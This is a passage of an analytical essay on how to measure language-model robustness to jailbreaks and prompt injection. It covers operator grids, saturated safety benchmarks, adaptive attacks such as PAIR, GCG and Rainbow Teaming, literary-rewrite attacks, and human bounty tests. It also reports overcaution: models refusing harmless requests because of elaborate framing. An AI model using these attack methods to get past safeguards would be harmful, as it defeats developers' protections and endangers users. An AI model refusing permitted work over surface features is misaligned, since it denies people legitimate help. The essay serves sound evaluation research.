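Any two columns contain all four combinations of "on" and "off". The reduction in prompts grows quickly with the number of operators. For each seed prompt, eight prompts cover every pair among SORRY-Bench's 20 operators, while testing every possible combination would take more than a million. Covering every pair for all 440 seed prompts would take 3,520 prompts, fewer than the 8,800 that SORRY-Bench uses to test the operators one at a time.

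In the usual eight-prompt array, one prompt is plain and the other seven combine about eleven operators each. A request that has been translated, encoded, misspelled and wrapped in several stories may be unreadable. If so, the model would fail to answer, and the tester would not learn whether any two of those operators work well together. To avoid this, a grid would need an array that limits the number of operators per prompt, which takes more prompts.

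Covering arrays became popular partly because a 2004 study found that each failure it examined could be triggered by a small number of settings. Richard Kuhn of NIST, Dolores Wallace and Albert Gallo studied fault reports for medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. Depending on the system, one setting or a combination of two was enough to trigger between 70 and 97 per cent of the failures, and no failure needed more than six. If that holds for other software, testing all combinations of up to six settings will find nearly every fault.

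There are good reasons to doubt that this carries over to jailbreaks. The reports describe faults that somebody had found, and people come across simple combinations more often than complicated ones. More importantly, software faults don't change in response to testing, whereas an attacker who expects a developer to have tested every pair of operators can start with triples. The four-prompt array above, for example, would miss an attack that needs all three operators.

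An attacker can also use operators that aren't in the array. FAR.AI's expert did much better than its random search because the expert knew which combinations were worth trying, whereas a covering array gives every combination equal weight.

Testing every pair of operators would still be better than testing them one at a time, because it would find the simplest composite attacks, which unskilled attackers are most likely to try.

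### Estimating what the tests haven't found

Since no practical set of tests covers everything, a tester would like to know how much is left to find. In 2018, Marcel Böhme proposed a method from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have yet to see. If n random tests have shown f₁ kinds of behaviour exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next test will show a new kind is

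P(new) ≈ f₁ / n

Suppose a tester sends a model 1,000 random prompts, sorts the replies into kinds and finds four kinds that occurred only once. The chance that the next reply will be of a new kind is about 4 in 1,000, or 0.4 per cent. If none of the replies so far was harmful, a harmful one would be a new kind, so the chance that the next reply will be harmful is at most roughly 0.4 per cent.

This works if the tests are random draws from a source that doesn't change. A fuzzer with feedback doesn't meet that condition. Suppose a program crashes only on the word "soup" and checks the letters in order, running new code after each correct one. A random four-letter input has a 1 in 456,976 chance of causing the crash. A fuzzer that changes one random letter at a time, always starting from its best input so far, needs about 104 tries for each letter, or 416 in total. The chance that its next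 input will cause the crash is zero until it has three letters right, then 1 in 104.

Böhme, Danushka Liyanage and Valentin Wüstholz called this problem adaptive bias in 2021. They found that estimates designed for random testing substantially understate the risk when a fuzzer uses feedback. An engineer who relied on these estimates might stop testing far too early, because reaching the intended level of safety would take many times longer.

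The jailbreak forecasts by Feng and colleagues and by Jones and colleagues would be too low for the same reason if the attacker learned from the replies. On a fixed grid, even the simple estimate f₁ / n has no clear meaning as a probability, because the grid's designers choose the prompts instead of drawing them at random.

### Coverage inside a neural network

Line coverage is almost useless for a neural network, because nearly every input runs the same lines of code. What changes is the pattern of activity in the network's neurons, the small units that pass signals to each other. In 2017, the developers of a testing tool called DeepXplore therefore proposed neuron coverage:

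neuron coverage = neurons that exceed a threshold on at least one test / all neurons

In 2020, Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether activating more neurons reveals more mistakes by changing standard adversarial attacks so that they also increased neuron coverage. The resulting tests found fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the network's answers towards particular labels. Tests can evidently activate more neurons without finding more mistakes, much as Mrs Hill's program can run every line without crashing. Whether a network gives the wrong answer depends on how its neurons act together, but neuron coverage counts them one at a time.

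In 2024, Shide Zhou and colleagues applied coverage measures to language models and found that jailbreak prompts and ordinary prompts activate noticeably different sets of neurons. A detector based on this difference classified about 94 per cent of prompts correctly. They also suggested using coverage to decide which prompts to test first and to guide the search for new jailbreaks.

Those uses are more promising than a coverage score because they draw on the model's internal activity to find the next test. But a difference between known jailbreaks and ordinary prompts doesn't show that a test suite with higher coverage would find more jailbreaks. The detector's accuracy was also measured on attacks that weren't designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner defeated a similar detector for image classifiers, and an attacker with white-box access to a language model could try the same approach.

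## Why do safety grids saturate, and what does a near-zero score then mean?

Suppose the developer runs the soup grid on next year's model and all ninety replies are safe, and three competitors' models get the same result. The grid is now saturated, meaning most models score near its limit and it no longer distinguishes between them. The models may still differ a great deal, but a customer would need another test to find out.

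A grid can stop being useful before the scores reach zero, because small rates are hard to compare. If attacks succeed 40 per cent of the time against one model and 20 per cent against another, about 40 independent prompts per model separate the rates by two standard errors. If the rates are 0.4 and 0.2 per cent, one is still double the other, but showing the difference takes about 6,000 prompts per model.

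### Five explanations for a zero

A near-zero score may mean that the model has become better at keeping secrets, but it could have other causes. The developer may have trained the model on role-play, Morse code and appeals to authority, so that it resists only those three disguises. The ninety prompts may have leaked into its training data. The model may refuse everything in Morse code, including harmless requests. Or the judge may fail to notice when the model reveals the secret in a poem.

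The score is the same in all five cases, so it takes further tests to tell them apart:

| Explanation | Further test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | New operators, and attackers who adapt | The attacks still fail |
| Training on the listed operators | The same requests with unfamiliar operators | More attacks succeed |
| Leaked prompts | New prompts with the same categories and operators | More attacks succeed |
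| Refusal of the disguise | Harmless requests in the same disguises | The model refuses those too |
| Judge error | People relabel replies that the judge marked safe | They find harmful ones |

Several explanations can apply to the same model. Training on known operators is useful, since unskilled attackers mostly copy known attacks. But a zero score that results from this training doesn't show that other attacks will fail too, which is what people usually want to conclude from it.

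### Fresh photographs and the same ranking

Language researchers have dealt with saturation for years. GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, appeared in 2018, and within about a year the best model scored above the human baseline. Its successor, SuperGLUE, came out in 2019, and models passed its human baseline in early 2021. That year, Douwe Kiela and colleagues described Dynabench, in which people write questions that the best current model gets wrong, so that the test gets harder as models improve. In 2026, Mubashara Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 benchmarks that major developers use in their technical reports and found nearly half saturated.

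A heavily used test can still rank models well. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of photographs that researchers had used to test classifiers for almost a decade. Many people suspected that the classifiers had become tuned to the original photographs. The team followed the original procedures closely and ran existing classifiers on the new sets. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the classifiers stayed in almost exactly the same order.

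Each point that newer classifiers gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new photographs. If those gains had come from tuning to the old test, they should have shrunk on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder and that reuse of the old test had not caused the drop.

This is good evidence that a benchmark can survive years of reuse. By analogy, a safety grid with new seed prompts and the same operators might well rank models in the same order as before. But an attacker doesn't draw prompts by the grid's procedure, and keeps looking for the model's weaknesses. On CIFAR-10, new photographs barely changed the order of classifiers, but Croce and Hein's stronger attacks moved one model from first place to seventeenth.

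The image classifiers also had widely spread scores, so they had a clear ranking to preserve. If every model scores between 99 and 100 per cent, the ranking may be mostly chance.

### What developers' own reports show

In the 2025 system card for GPT-5, which describes how OpenAI tested the model, the company wrote that its standard test of forbidden requests had become "relatively saturated" and was no longer useful for detecting small changes. OpenAI planned to replace the test with Production Benchmarks, which use difficult conversations that resemble real use.

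OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows a fixed test filling up. It gives the share of known prompt injections that each model resisted, for attacks delivered through connected services and for stronger attacks delivered through search results and other tools:

| | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected services | 64.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
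| Search and other tools | 42.3% | 56.8% | 69.7% | – | 91.0% |

Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) dropped both tests because they were saturated. The first had become nearly useless in one model generation.

OpenAI now measures resistance to prompt injection with GPT-Red, a language model that it trained to find attacks. On injections hidden in outside material, the share of queries that the defending model withstood rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent with Astra. Attacks still succeeded on 0.21 per cent of queries, a rate that would give an attacker with 100 independent queries a 19 per cent chance of at least one success. OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so part of the gain may be specific to that kind of attacker.

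OpenAI reports two jailbreak tests. The first uses a fixed set of prompts that attacking models wrote to get past earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI kept out of Astra's training, which is a sensible check for training on the listed operators. In the second test, attackers also kept out of training probe the model over several turns and adjust to its answers. The model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it withstands all n. Astra did better than earlier models on both tests.

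The fixed set exaggerates the improvement, however, because its prompts were aimed at the older models. If two equally robust models each fail on a random 10 per cent of candidate prompts, and a tester keeps only the prompts on which the older model failed, the older model will fail on all of them and the newer one on about 10 per cent. OpenAI acknowledges that the low scores of older models on this set are expected. The Production Benchmarks have a milder form of the same problem, since OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly. In a separate statement about Astra's safeguards, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI chose those prompts in the same way, some of that gap is also due to selection.

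### A harder test that was no harder

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described its single-message tests as nearly saturated. The model gave harmless replies to 99.64 per cent of harmful requests. The company keeps the tests because they still reveal clear regressions. For example, the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to harmful single messages somewhat more often than recent Claude models had.

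Anthropic also tried to make the test harder, but the new version was much larger and hardly any more difficult. It generated 70,000 new harmful requests and experimented with making their purpose less explicit. Opus 4.6 still replied harmlessly 99.18 per cent of the time. The new requests were all in English, so the relevant comparison is with the original English requests, on which the figure was 99.11 per cent. For the three other Claude models in the comparison, the new set lowered the English score by at most 0.4 percentage points.

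The company got a more interesting result from 70,000 harmless requests on sensitive topics, to which it added academic framing and elaborate justifications. These are the percentages that each model wrongly refused, all in English:

| | Original requests | With elaborate framing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.37% | 0.04% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.22% | 0.83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.04% | 6.01% |
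| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.04% | 8.50% |

Sonnet 4.5 tended to treat a detailed back story as an attempt to fake legitimacy. In one case it refused to tell a self-described medical student about the common symptoms of chemical exposure. This is direct evidence that the look of a request can trigger a refusal, which the model's responses to the original harmless requests did not show. On a grid, the same tendency would make Sonnet 4.5 look more robust against any operator that adds a back story.

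### Attacks that appear after the freeze

A benchmark's list of attacks starts to go out of date as soon as its designers finalize it. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to add new attacks to tests sooner. One language model reads a research paper and plans a program to run the attack, a second writes the program, and a third checks it against the plan. This takes 28 minutes per attack on average. Across 30 attacks, the reproduced success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average, and the overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out.

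The team then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, with the same requests and the same judge. The attacks come from papers dated October 2023 to December 2025, so a benchmark frozen at the end of 2024 would have contained only 12 of them. It would have missed the most successful attack on GPT-5.1, which was published in October 2025 and worked 94 per cent of the time. The average success rate on GPT-5.1 across all 30 attacks was 29.5 per cent, and six of them never worked.

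GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average attack success rate, at 9.13 per cent. Half of the attacks never succeeded against it, but one from February 2025 succeeded 82 per cent of the time and one from October 2025 about 51 per cent. Without those two, the average would be 5 per cent. A benchmark frozen before 2025 would therefore have missed the two attacks that matter most and made a good score look even better.

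Some old attacks still work, though. One from October 2024 succeeded 78 per cent of the time against GPT-5.1, while one from June 2025 never succeeded. Developers may have trained against only some published attacks, or newer models may resist some techniques for unrelated reasons. Fang and colleagues can't separate these explanations because they don't know what the models were trained on.

Attacks that use feedback can also stop working on newer models. TAP, an automated attack from December 2023 that revises its prompts in response to the target's replies, succeeded in 86 per cent of the team's trials against GPT-4o and never against GPT-5.1. Attacks that use the target's replies were the most successful kind on average over the ten models, at 60.3 per cent. Against GPT-5.1 they succeeded in only 26.8 per cent of trials, while attacks that draw several candidates and keep the best reached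 50.9 per cent. Attacks that use feedback adapt their prompts to the target, but their designers fixed the instructions and the general style of attack in advance. A score of zero against an old automated attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness to a person who can change the style as well.

### What five new operators revealed

If models only resist familiar disguises, unfamiliar ones should succeed. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, tested this on 31 models. They had a language model rewrite harmful requests from AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark, as five kinds of literary or scholarly exercise, such as analysing a story or settling a theological dispute. The attacks were static, with one try per prompt.

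The plain requests got unsafe replies 3.84 per cent of the time. The paper's results section gives a rate of 55.14 per cent for the rewritten requests alone, and its headline figure for the benchmark is 55.75 per cent. Either figure is more than fourteen times the rate for plain requests. The five operators' success rates ranged from 36.8 to 64.7 per cent.

Large differences between companies also appeared only on the rewritten requests. The published figures imply that Moonshot AI's model gave unsafe replies to about 2 per cent of plain requests and Anthropic's models to about 3 per cent. On the rewritten requests, the rates were 74 per cent for Moonshot AI and 17 per cent for Anthropic. A customer who compared only the plain-request rates would have chosen Moonshot AI's model, which was much less safe on rewritten requests.

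Three of the models had done well on tests described above:

| | Earlier test | Unsafe replies, earlier test | Unsafe replies, new operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's harder requests | 0.8% | 15.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic's harder requests | 1.4% | 25.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30 published attacks | 9.1% | 55.6% |

The contrast is even sharper for Gemma 4 31B, which was one of the three models that did better under the MLCommons attacks than on plain requests, but gave unsafe replies to 68.4 per cent of the rewritten requests.

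These comparisons are rough because each test had its own judge, and the one used by Galisai and colleagues probably marked too many replies unsafe. It consisted of three language models that voted on each reply and were told to mark it unsafe when in doubt. A safe reply had to refuse the request, among other things, so a model that completed the literary exercise without giving any harmful detail would not clearly qualify. Plain requests mostly get flat refusals, which are easy to label, so this strictness would raise the unsafe rate much more for the rewritten requests.

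Judge error is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Even if the judges here wrongly flagged 37.9 per cent of safe replies, as the MLCommons judge did in its calibration, and caught every unsafe one, the true rate of unsafe replies to rewritten requests would still be about 28 per cent, seven times the rate for plain requests.

Other studies have found the same pattern. In *Say It Differently* (2025), changing only the tone of HarmBench requests, for example to sound curious or vulnerable, raised the success rate against one small Llama model from 7 to 65 per cent. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group as the humanities benchmark, reports a 71.3 per cent success rate for one of the five operators on 26 models.

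In that paper, even the resistant models rarely pointed out the harmful content in the story, so they may have refused because the prompt looked odd. This could also partly explain Anthropic's low rates. Running harmless requests through the same five operators would help settle the question, but Galisai and colleagues didn't do this.

The five operators are now public, so developers can train on them. If next year's models score near zero on this benchmark, readers will have to consider the same five explanations as for any other near-zero score.

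### Keeping the test secret

An obvious remedy is to hide the test. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, rated 26 benchmarks on how well they guard against misleading their users. One part of the rating, longevity, covers precautions against the test losing its value over time. Each possible failure has a severity s between 0 and 1, and its likelihood starts at 1. A precaution that cuts the severity by a share a and the likelihood by a share b earns

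points = s − s(1 − a)(1 − b)

For example, the team gave a severity of 0.8 to the risk that developers run a benchmark as often as they like. Restricting access cuts the likelihood by 70 per cent, which earns 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.56 points. The team then rescaled the totals to run from 0 to 100.

Twenty of the 26 benchmarks scored 11 or lower for longevity, mostly because academic researchers publish their data so that others can check it. The only two that scored above 28 keep their tests private: AILuminate, with 75, and the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, with 52.

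These scores measure precautions, not how long a benchmark lasted. They rest on expert judgment, and some of the rating's developers also worked on AILuminate. McGregor and colleagues compared longevity scores with the speed of saturation for seven benchmarks. Model scores on private ARC-AGI rose little between 2019 and mid-2024, while the other benchmarks saturated faster, but the team says seven benchmarks are far too few to support a conclusion. In their larger study, Akhtar and colleagues found that hiding the test data gave no protection against saturation.

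These findings are compatible because keeping prompts secret stops developers from training on those exact prompts but doesn't stop models from improving at the task. Most of the benchmarks in both studies measure ability. On a safety test, score inflation from training on the exact prompts may be a larger part of the problem.

MLCommons hides more than most benchmark makers do. Maple and colleagues withhold the prompts, the identity of the operators and the models that make up the judge, but let authorised auditors inspect them. Hiding the judge keeps developers from using it to screen their models' replies. The secrecy also means that other researchers can't check the results.

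A hidden grid is still only partly secret, because its seed prompts and operators come from public sources. A developer who trains on the public prompts and the attack literature will cover much of the grid without seeing it. Testing a closed model also requires sending the prompts to its developer's servers, so the test is no longer fully secret once it has been used there.

A secret grid is also as static as a public one. If the tester keeps the ninety soup prompts private, the model can't have memorised them, but a refusal still has no effect on the next prompt. Hiding the prompts makes the score a more accurate measure of how the model handles those ninety, but the tester still doesn't learn how it would handle a new prompt that an attacker wrote after reading its replies.

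## How can a test include adaptive attackers and still compare models fairly?

An adaptive attacker chooses each message based on the model's earlier replies, so different models don't get the same prompts as they would in a fixed grid. If one model reveals a secret recipe after 20 messages and another does so only after 200, the second may be safer, or the attacker may have had less luck with it.

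Testers can include adaptive attackers and still use the same judge and the same kind of attacker for every model, with the same goals, access and budget. They then compare how well each model resists the same amount of effort, even though the prompts may differ.

### What to keep equal

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains when two attack success rates are comparable. Both tests must use the same threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals, access and resources, and what counts as success. They must also use the same method to combine several attempts at one goal into a single result. Otherwise the two rates measure different things, as if a medical trial compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

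Published comparisons often give one attack more attempts than another. In one, an attack that resamples a model's replies under many settings succeeded 89 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for GCG, a gradient search. But the resampling attack drew 392 replies to each request and kept the most promising one, while GCG got a single reply. If each reply has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98 per cent of the time.

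An adaptive test needs a baseline that allows the same number of tries without adaptation. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request 50 times to Llama 2 7B, set to give very random replies, 83 per cent of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88 per cent on the same model with about as many tries, although the two studies did not use identical judges.

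Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small models and found that changing the attack budget can reverse how two attacks rank. On Vicuna-7B, an attack that keeps rewording the request succeeded 64 per cent of the time, and one that wraps it in layers of fiction succeeded 32 per cent of the time. With each limited to five replies per request, the rewording attack's rate fell to 16 per cent and the fiction attack's rose to 66 per cent. The limit also cut the rewording attack from five starting points to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

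The choice of judge made an even larger difference. Attacks that translate the request into a less common language succeeded 96 per cent of the time when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7 per cent of the time when a language model checked for a useful answer. Of 50 Vicuna replies the team reviewed, 31 only translated the request back into English. The ranking of the models changed less from judge to judge than the ranking of the attacks. On average over the eight attacks, all three judges ranked Llama 2 safest, Qwen3 second and Vicuna last, even though the average attack success rate against Llama 2 ranged from 10 to 45 per cent depending on the judge.

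Using the same judge for every model can still make a comparison unfair if the judge's error rates differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge correctly labels 80 per cent of each model's replies. The judge could still report success rates of 60 per cent for the first model and 46 per cent for the second if it caught 90 per cent of the first model's harmful replies and wrongly flagged 30 per cent of its safe ones, but caught 76 per cent and wrongly flagged 16 per cent for the second. Testers should check the judge against human labels separately for each model.

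Equal access isn't always realistic, because real attackers have white-box access to open-weights models but only black-box access to closed ones. Limiting the test to black-box access gives attackers equal access to both models but understates what they could do to the open one. A tester can report results with equal access and with the access that real attackers have.

### Measuring effort in computation

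Ten steps of GCG take far more computation than ten messages from a template, so giving attacks the same number of tries may not give them the same amount of computation. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are basic arithmetic steps. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2NL FLOPs. The team adds up the FLOPs for the target, the judge, any attacking model and any gradients.

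For an attack that may take up to λ steps and stops when it succeeds, they define

R(λ) = share of requests broken within λ steps

C(λ) = average FLOPs spent per request within λ steps

Plotting R against C as λ increases gives a risk-compute curve. One summary of the curve is the computation needed to break half the requests:

C@50% = smallest C(λ) for which R(λ) ≥ 50%

This resembles Budget@τ, which counts tries, and FAR.AI's estimate in dollars. The other summary, average efficiency, is meant to show how much risk the attacker gains for the computation spent:

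AE = (1/C_max) × area under the curve

where C_max is the computation at the largest budget. As written, this formula gives an average risk between 0 and 1. The published values are in risk per trillion FLOPs, so the team apparently divided by the computation a second time.

Ehghaghi and colleagues ran three attacks for up to ten steps on small open models. Two of the models are Qwen3-4B and a version of it with extra safety training, called SafeRL. C@50% is in trillions of FLOPs:

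| Attack | Qwen3-4B, C@50% | SafeRL, C@50% | Qwen3-4B, broken in ten steps | SafeRL, broken in ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 21.2 | 24.5 | 86% | 83% |
| PAIR (rewriting with feedback) | 31.3 | 44.8 | 98% | 75% |
| GCG (gradients) | not reached | 189.0 | 36% | 67% |

The safety training helped against PAIR but made the model easier to break with GCG. Under PAIR the two models' curves also cross, so the original model is safer against an attacker with very little computation. A single ranking of the two models would be misleading, because which one is safer depends on the attack and the attacker's computing budget.

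The curves also show that some protection applies only to attacks that need a lot of computation. Between the 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the computation needed to break half the requests rose twentyfold for GCG but less than threefold for templates. In SafeRL, breaking half the harassment requests took about five times as much computation as breaking half the cybercrime requests.

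Computation is a poor measure of human effort, though, because a skilled person who finds a jailbreak in ten messages uses almost no computation. Including the judge also inflates the totals. With the text lengths that Ehghaghi and colleagues report, the judge would account for roughly nine-tenths of the computation in each template attempt on a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model, and an attacker who reads the replies wouldn't need a judge. None of the three attacks targets a specific defence, so the team expects stronger attacks to lower its estimates of robustness.

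### Searching within a grid

A tester can also keep the grid's categories and use a search algorithm to generate the prompts. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method for jailbreaks, with ten risk categories and ten attack styles. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far.

At each step, the program picks a prompt from one cell and chooses a different cell to improve, favouring cells whose prompts work badly. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the chosen cell. It might turn a role-play that works for fraud into an appeal to authority about the soup. A judge then compares the target's reply with the one from the cell's current prompt, and the program keeps the prompt that drew the more harmful reply.

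After 2,000 steps, about 92 per cent of the prompts in the grid succeeded against two Llama models and 98 per cent against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The search did worse when it started from scratch each time or reworked prompts only within their own cells, so what works in one cell evidently helps in others.

These success rates don't mean the same as a fixed grid's, because each cell contains the best of many attempts. They also leave little room to compare models when the search succeeds in nearly every cell, since the rates are then all close to 100% instead of close to zero. The number of steps the search needed to reach that level would separate the models better.

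A later version, *RainbowPlus* (2025), keeps several prompts in each cell of the grid. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) searches over attack strategies instead of exact wording, which makes the results easier to read but narrows the search. *T-MAP* (2026) applies the method to agents that use tools, and cautions that filling more cells doesn't prove the attacks are diverse.

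Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, used a 25-by-25 grid. One side measures how indirect a request is and the other how much authority the user claims. They compared five ways of finding attacks, each with 15,000 queries. The table shows how many of the 625 cells had a harm score above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Search | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
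| Random | 30 | 3 | 0 |
| GCG | 173 | 0 | not run |
| TAP | 255 | 68 | 0 |
| PAIR | 291 | 73 | 0 |
| Grid search | 370 | 146 | 0 |

The three models rank in the same order under every search, which is encouraging, but they differ so much that almost any test would separate them. The number of weak cells found depends heavily on the search. In GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR found half as many as the grid search, and GCG found none.

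An empty cell can also mislead, because the search may have failed to write a suitable prompt for it. On GPT-OSS-20B, the grid search filled 227 cells with prompts and PAIR filled 395, so many of the cells that the grid search left empty could have been filled.

GPT-5-Mini's zeros also need checking. All four searches reached the same maximum score, 0.50, and the grid search's average was 0.47. The model may be very robust, but the identical maximums could also come from how the judges score a refusal.

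### Renewing a fixed test

*Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) uses adaptive attacks to build a fixed test. The team ran existing attack programs against four small open models, using 200 HarmBench requests. They pooled the resulting prompts, tried them on all four models and kept 500. Every other model then gets the same 500 prompts. When the test becomes outdated, the team can add new attacks or models and run the process again.

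A useful test has to break models and also tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues measure the second quality by the share of model pairs whose 95 per cent intervals don't overlap. With ten models there are 45 pairs:

| Prompts | Average attack success rate | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench requests | 18.4% | 34 |
| Random choice from the pool | 53.1% | 39 |
| Those that broke the most development models | 81.8% | 32 |
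| The best few for each request | 73.3% | 38 |

The prompts with the highest success rate separate the fewest pairs of models because they work on nearly every model. Choosing the best prompts for each request lowers the success rate somewhat but separates six more pairs.

The rankings also stayed fairly stable when the team built a second benchmark with none of the first one's prompts. Only four of the 45 pairs changed order. Removing all Llama models from the development set barely changed the scores of the two Llama-based models that the team checked.

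The test is still static for the model being tested, because the attacks were adapted to other models. Llama3-8B-RR, which uses the Circuit Breakers defence, ranked as the safest model, with an attack success rate of only 7 per cent. But when Nasr and colleagues attacked that defence directly, they succeeded every time. Zhang and colleagues say that their method does not replace red-teaming.

### Paying people to attack

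People in Nasr and colleagues' contest found attacks that the automated search had missed, so a test without people is likely to overestimate robustness. Anthropic has run several large human tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, which filter user inputs and model outputs. It trained these classifiers on examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content.

In the first test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that drew detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a less restrictive version. In February 2025 it invited the public to try to make that version answer eight forbidden questions. Participants spent roughly 3,700 hours, and four of them got through all eight questions,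 one with a universal jailbreak.

The second version may look weaker, but these results don't show that it was. If people find a universal jailbreak once in 3,700 hours on average, 3,000 hours will pass without one 44 per cent of the time:

e^(−3000/3700) ≈ 0.44

The participants and questions also changed between the two tests. In January 2026 Anthropic described Constitutional Classifiers++, a successor that uses less compute. In over 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight questions that were as detailed as an undefended model's. But if testers found universal jailbreaks at the same rate as before, they would still find none in 1,700 hours 63 per cent of the time, so this result doesn't establish an improvement either.

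Total hours are a crude budget, since an hour from an expert is worth more than an hour from a beginner. For a fairer comparison, the same teams should attack every model, in an order that balances the effect of practice. With four teams and four models, the schedule could be:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Team 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Team 3 | C | D | B | A |
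| Team 4 | D | A | C | B |

This arrangement is a Latin square, which Fisher used in field experiments. Every team attacks every model, and each model appears once each week, so no model faces only practised attackers. If skill and practice help equally against all four models, they cancel out of the comparison. They won't cancel if a team knows one model particularly well, which is an interaction between team and model. Hiding the models' names, as Gray Swan does in its competitions, reduces that problem.

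### How the instructions change the result

Attackers' behaviour also depends on what the organisers tell them. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 human red-teaming exercises and 190 automated methods. The time allowed ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks, and the instructions from a single line to several hundred words. Some never explained what would count as harm.

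To measure the effect, the team took the instructions from five real exercises and adapted them to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The same language model wrote 100 attacks from each version and refined them with PAIR against five models. The attack success rate was 21.7 per cent when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4 per cent when they didn't. It was 15.1 per cent when the instructions included a definition of harm and 18.7 per cent when they didn't. These averages come from only five original texts, so other differences between the texts may explain part of the gaps.

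In the team's statistical model, a typical change of target model multiplied the odds of a successful attack by 1.31, and a typical change in the kind of harm multiplied them by 1.24. The kind of harm attackers are asked to elicit can therefore matter almost as much as which model they attack.

Giving every model the same instructions doesn't fully solve the problem, because the comparison can depend on what the instructions ask for. When they asked for physical harm in general, attacks succeeded 13.9 per cent of the time against GLM-5.2 and 14.6 per cent on average across all five models. When they named a specific poison, the rates were 5.3 per cent for GLM-5.2 and 12.5 per cent on average. If each model contributed about the same number of replies, the average for the other four was about 15 per cent under the general instructions and 14 per cent under the specific ones. GLM-5.2 therefore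 looks about as safe as the others under the general instructions, but under the specific ones attacks succeeded nearly three times as often against the others. A fair test would use several versions of the instructions on every model and publish the results for each version.

This simulation used an automated attacker, and people may respond to instructions differently, but the main patterns held when a stronger model wrote the attacks. Automated attackers also vary in skill. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, one attacking model benefited far more from feedback than another.

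### Failed searches and lucky ones

In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) trained agents to ignore prompt injections. On AgentDojo, the success rate of static attacks on one model, Gemma-4-12B, fell from 39.5 to 1.0 per cent. They then tried an adaptive attack, PISmith, which rewards an attacking program when its injections work. For most combinations of model and defence, the reward stayed at zero throughout, so the program had nothing to learn from.

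The team left these runs out of their results and claimed robustness only against static attacks, though they could have reported a perfect score. They wrote that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". They were right, since Carlini and Wagner broke the most resistant image detector they tested only after a first attack had failed.

*Risk Under Pressure* handles failed attacks less carefully. It lists an attack's cost as infinite if the attack doesn't reach 50 per cent within the budget, as with GCG against Qwen3-4B. That search ran for ten steps, while a normal GCG run has 500, so "not reached in ten steps" would be more accurate.

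A tester can check whether a search works by planting a weakness, as software engineers plant faults. The tester would train a copy of the model to comply with one unusual kind of request, then run the search on the copy. If the search misses the planted weakness, then finding no weakness in the real model is little evidence that the model is safe. It is stronger evidence if the search finds the planted one, although the real weaknesses may be harder to find.

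A successful attack can mislead too, because searches involve chance. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, that an attack with a high success rate may not work consistently when repeated. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, compared searches that sort prompts into groups as they go, without a fixed grid. They ran each search ten times, with 2,000 evaluations per run, and still couldn't tell reliably which of their two grouping methods found stronger attacks. A comparison of two models based on one run each could easily reverse on a second try.

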